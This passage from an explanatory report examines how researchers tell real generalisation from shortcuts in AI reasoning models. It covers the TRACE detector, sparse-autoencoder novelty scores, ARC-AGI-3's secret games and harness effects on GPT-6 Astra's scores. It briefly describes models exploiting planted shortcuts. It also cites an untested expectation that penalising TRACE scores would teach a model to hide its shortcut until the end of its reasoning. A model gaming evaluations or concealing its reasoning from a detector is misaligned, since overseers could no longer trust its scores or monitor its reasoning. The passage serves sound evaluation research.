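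All the shortcuts in these tests were planted, and Zhang and colleagues' models had only 3 to 4 billion parameters. The detectors can run without a second distribution, but to measure their accuracy, both teams needed changed problems or verifiers to decide which responses were shortcuts.

Using TRACE as a training signal could make it less useful as a test. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising responses with high TRACE scores would teach a model to hide its shortcut until the end of its reasoning, but they did not test this.

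### Why outsiders can't run the strict test on frontier models

The strict test needs examples of the training problems, test problems that differ from them in a known way, a copy of the model from before self-training, and ideally a second training run with one thing changed. Developers of closed frontier models usually provide none of these. Outsiders need the training examples to tell which test problems are in-distribution, and the earlier copy to tell whether a gap grew during self-training or was there from the start.

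Outsiders can detect a shortcut in a closed model, as Helff and colleagues did by renaming the trains in GPT-5 Mini's answers, but they can't show that self-training caused it. Tests such as TRACE are also hard to run on closed models, because they cut the reasoning short and some developers hide it.

Even with open models, there is so much training data that it is hard to tell which problems are new to the model. Suresh and colleagues used a small model trained only on simple stories without typos, so they could be confident that text with typos was new to it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. When every word contained a typo, the text activated nearly 30% more features than clean text.

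One score of how unfamiliar an input is to the model combines the number and rarity of an autoencoder's active features with its reconstruction error. This score could help researchers choose out-of-distribution problems without searching the training data. However, computing it requires access to the model's internals, and a shortcut may still work on an unfamiliar input.

### Secret tasks as a substitute

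When the training data are unknown, researchers can write new tasks and keep them secret. ARC-AGI-3 is a leading example. It is a set of turn-based games in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by playing. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 25 public games and 110 private ones. Of the private games, 55 are called "semi-private" because testing commercial models on them means sending the games to the developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. The other 55 are for the official competition.

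The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, but they are also much harder for both people and AI. A gap between a model's public and private scores could therefore come from the difference in difficulty rather than from a shortcut, as could a gap between its GSM8K and MATH scores.

A high score on ARC-AGI-3 requires efficient play. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a level is the ratio of human actions to model actions, squared and capped at 100%. A model therefore scores 1% if it takes 100 actions where a person needs 10. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1% overall.

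In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different sets of scores for the same model on the semi-private games. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
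| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses older parts of a long conversation. The games are the same in both cases.

Astra scored 62.7% on the new games, but 98.6% at the same effort level when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so most of the missing points came from how the harness handled memory. Without that comparison, the 62.7% might look like evidence that Astra's skills only partly carried over. This memory effect is similar to the length-limit problem, and the 35.9-point difference is larger than many of the OOD losses in the table at the start of this section.

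A gap between two models' scores can also come from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that same harness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI had already reported 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol using its own settings.

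A score near 100% on secret games is unlikely to come from memorised solutions, but it could still come from extensive practice on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises this possibility for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% in July 2026. Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public.

Opus 5 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning considers this consistent with training on similar games, but one unusual game is weak evidence, and his results can't show what data Anthropic used.

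Public games are even weaker evidence. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on the 25 public games but warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after those games. The researchers hid the benchmark's name and the games' identifiers, but a model could still recognise a game by its appearance or behaviour.

Skill can also lie in the software around a model. In an earlier test described by The Decoder, Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

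ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's result proves general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world. Secret tasks can show that a model handles problems whose solutions it hasn't seen. To find out how it does so, researchers still need variants on which a suspected shortcut fails, which they can include in a secret set as easily as in a public one.

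Replacing public tasks with secret ones can also introduce confounds. The Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny, in *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, reports that a new version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of models, includes many secret tasks. Scores for Chinese open models fell by tens of percent overnight. But many of the new tasks are also deliberately ambiguous, so the fall doesn't show how much those models had relied on familiarity with the old questions.
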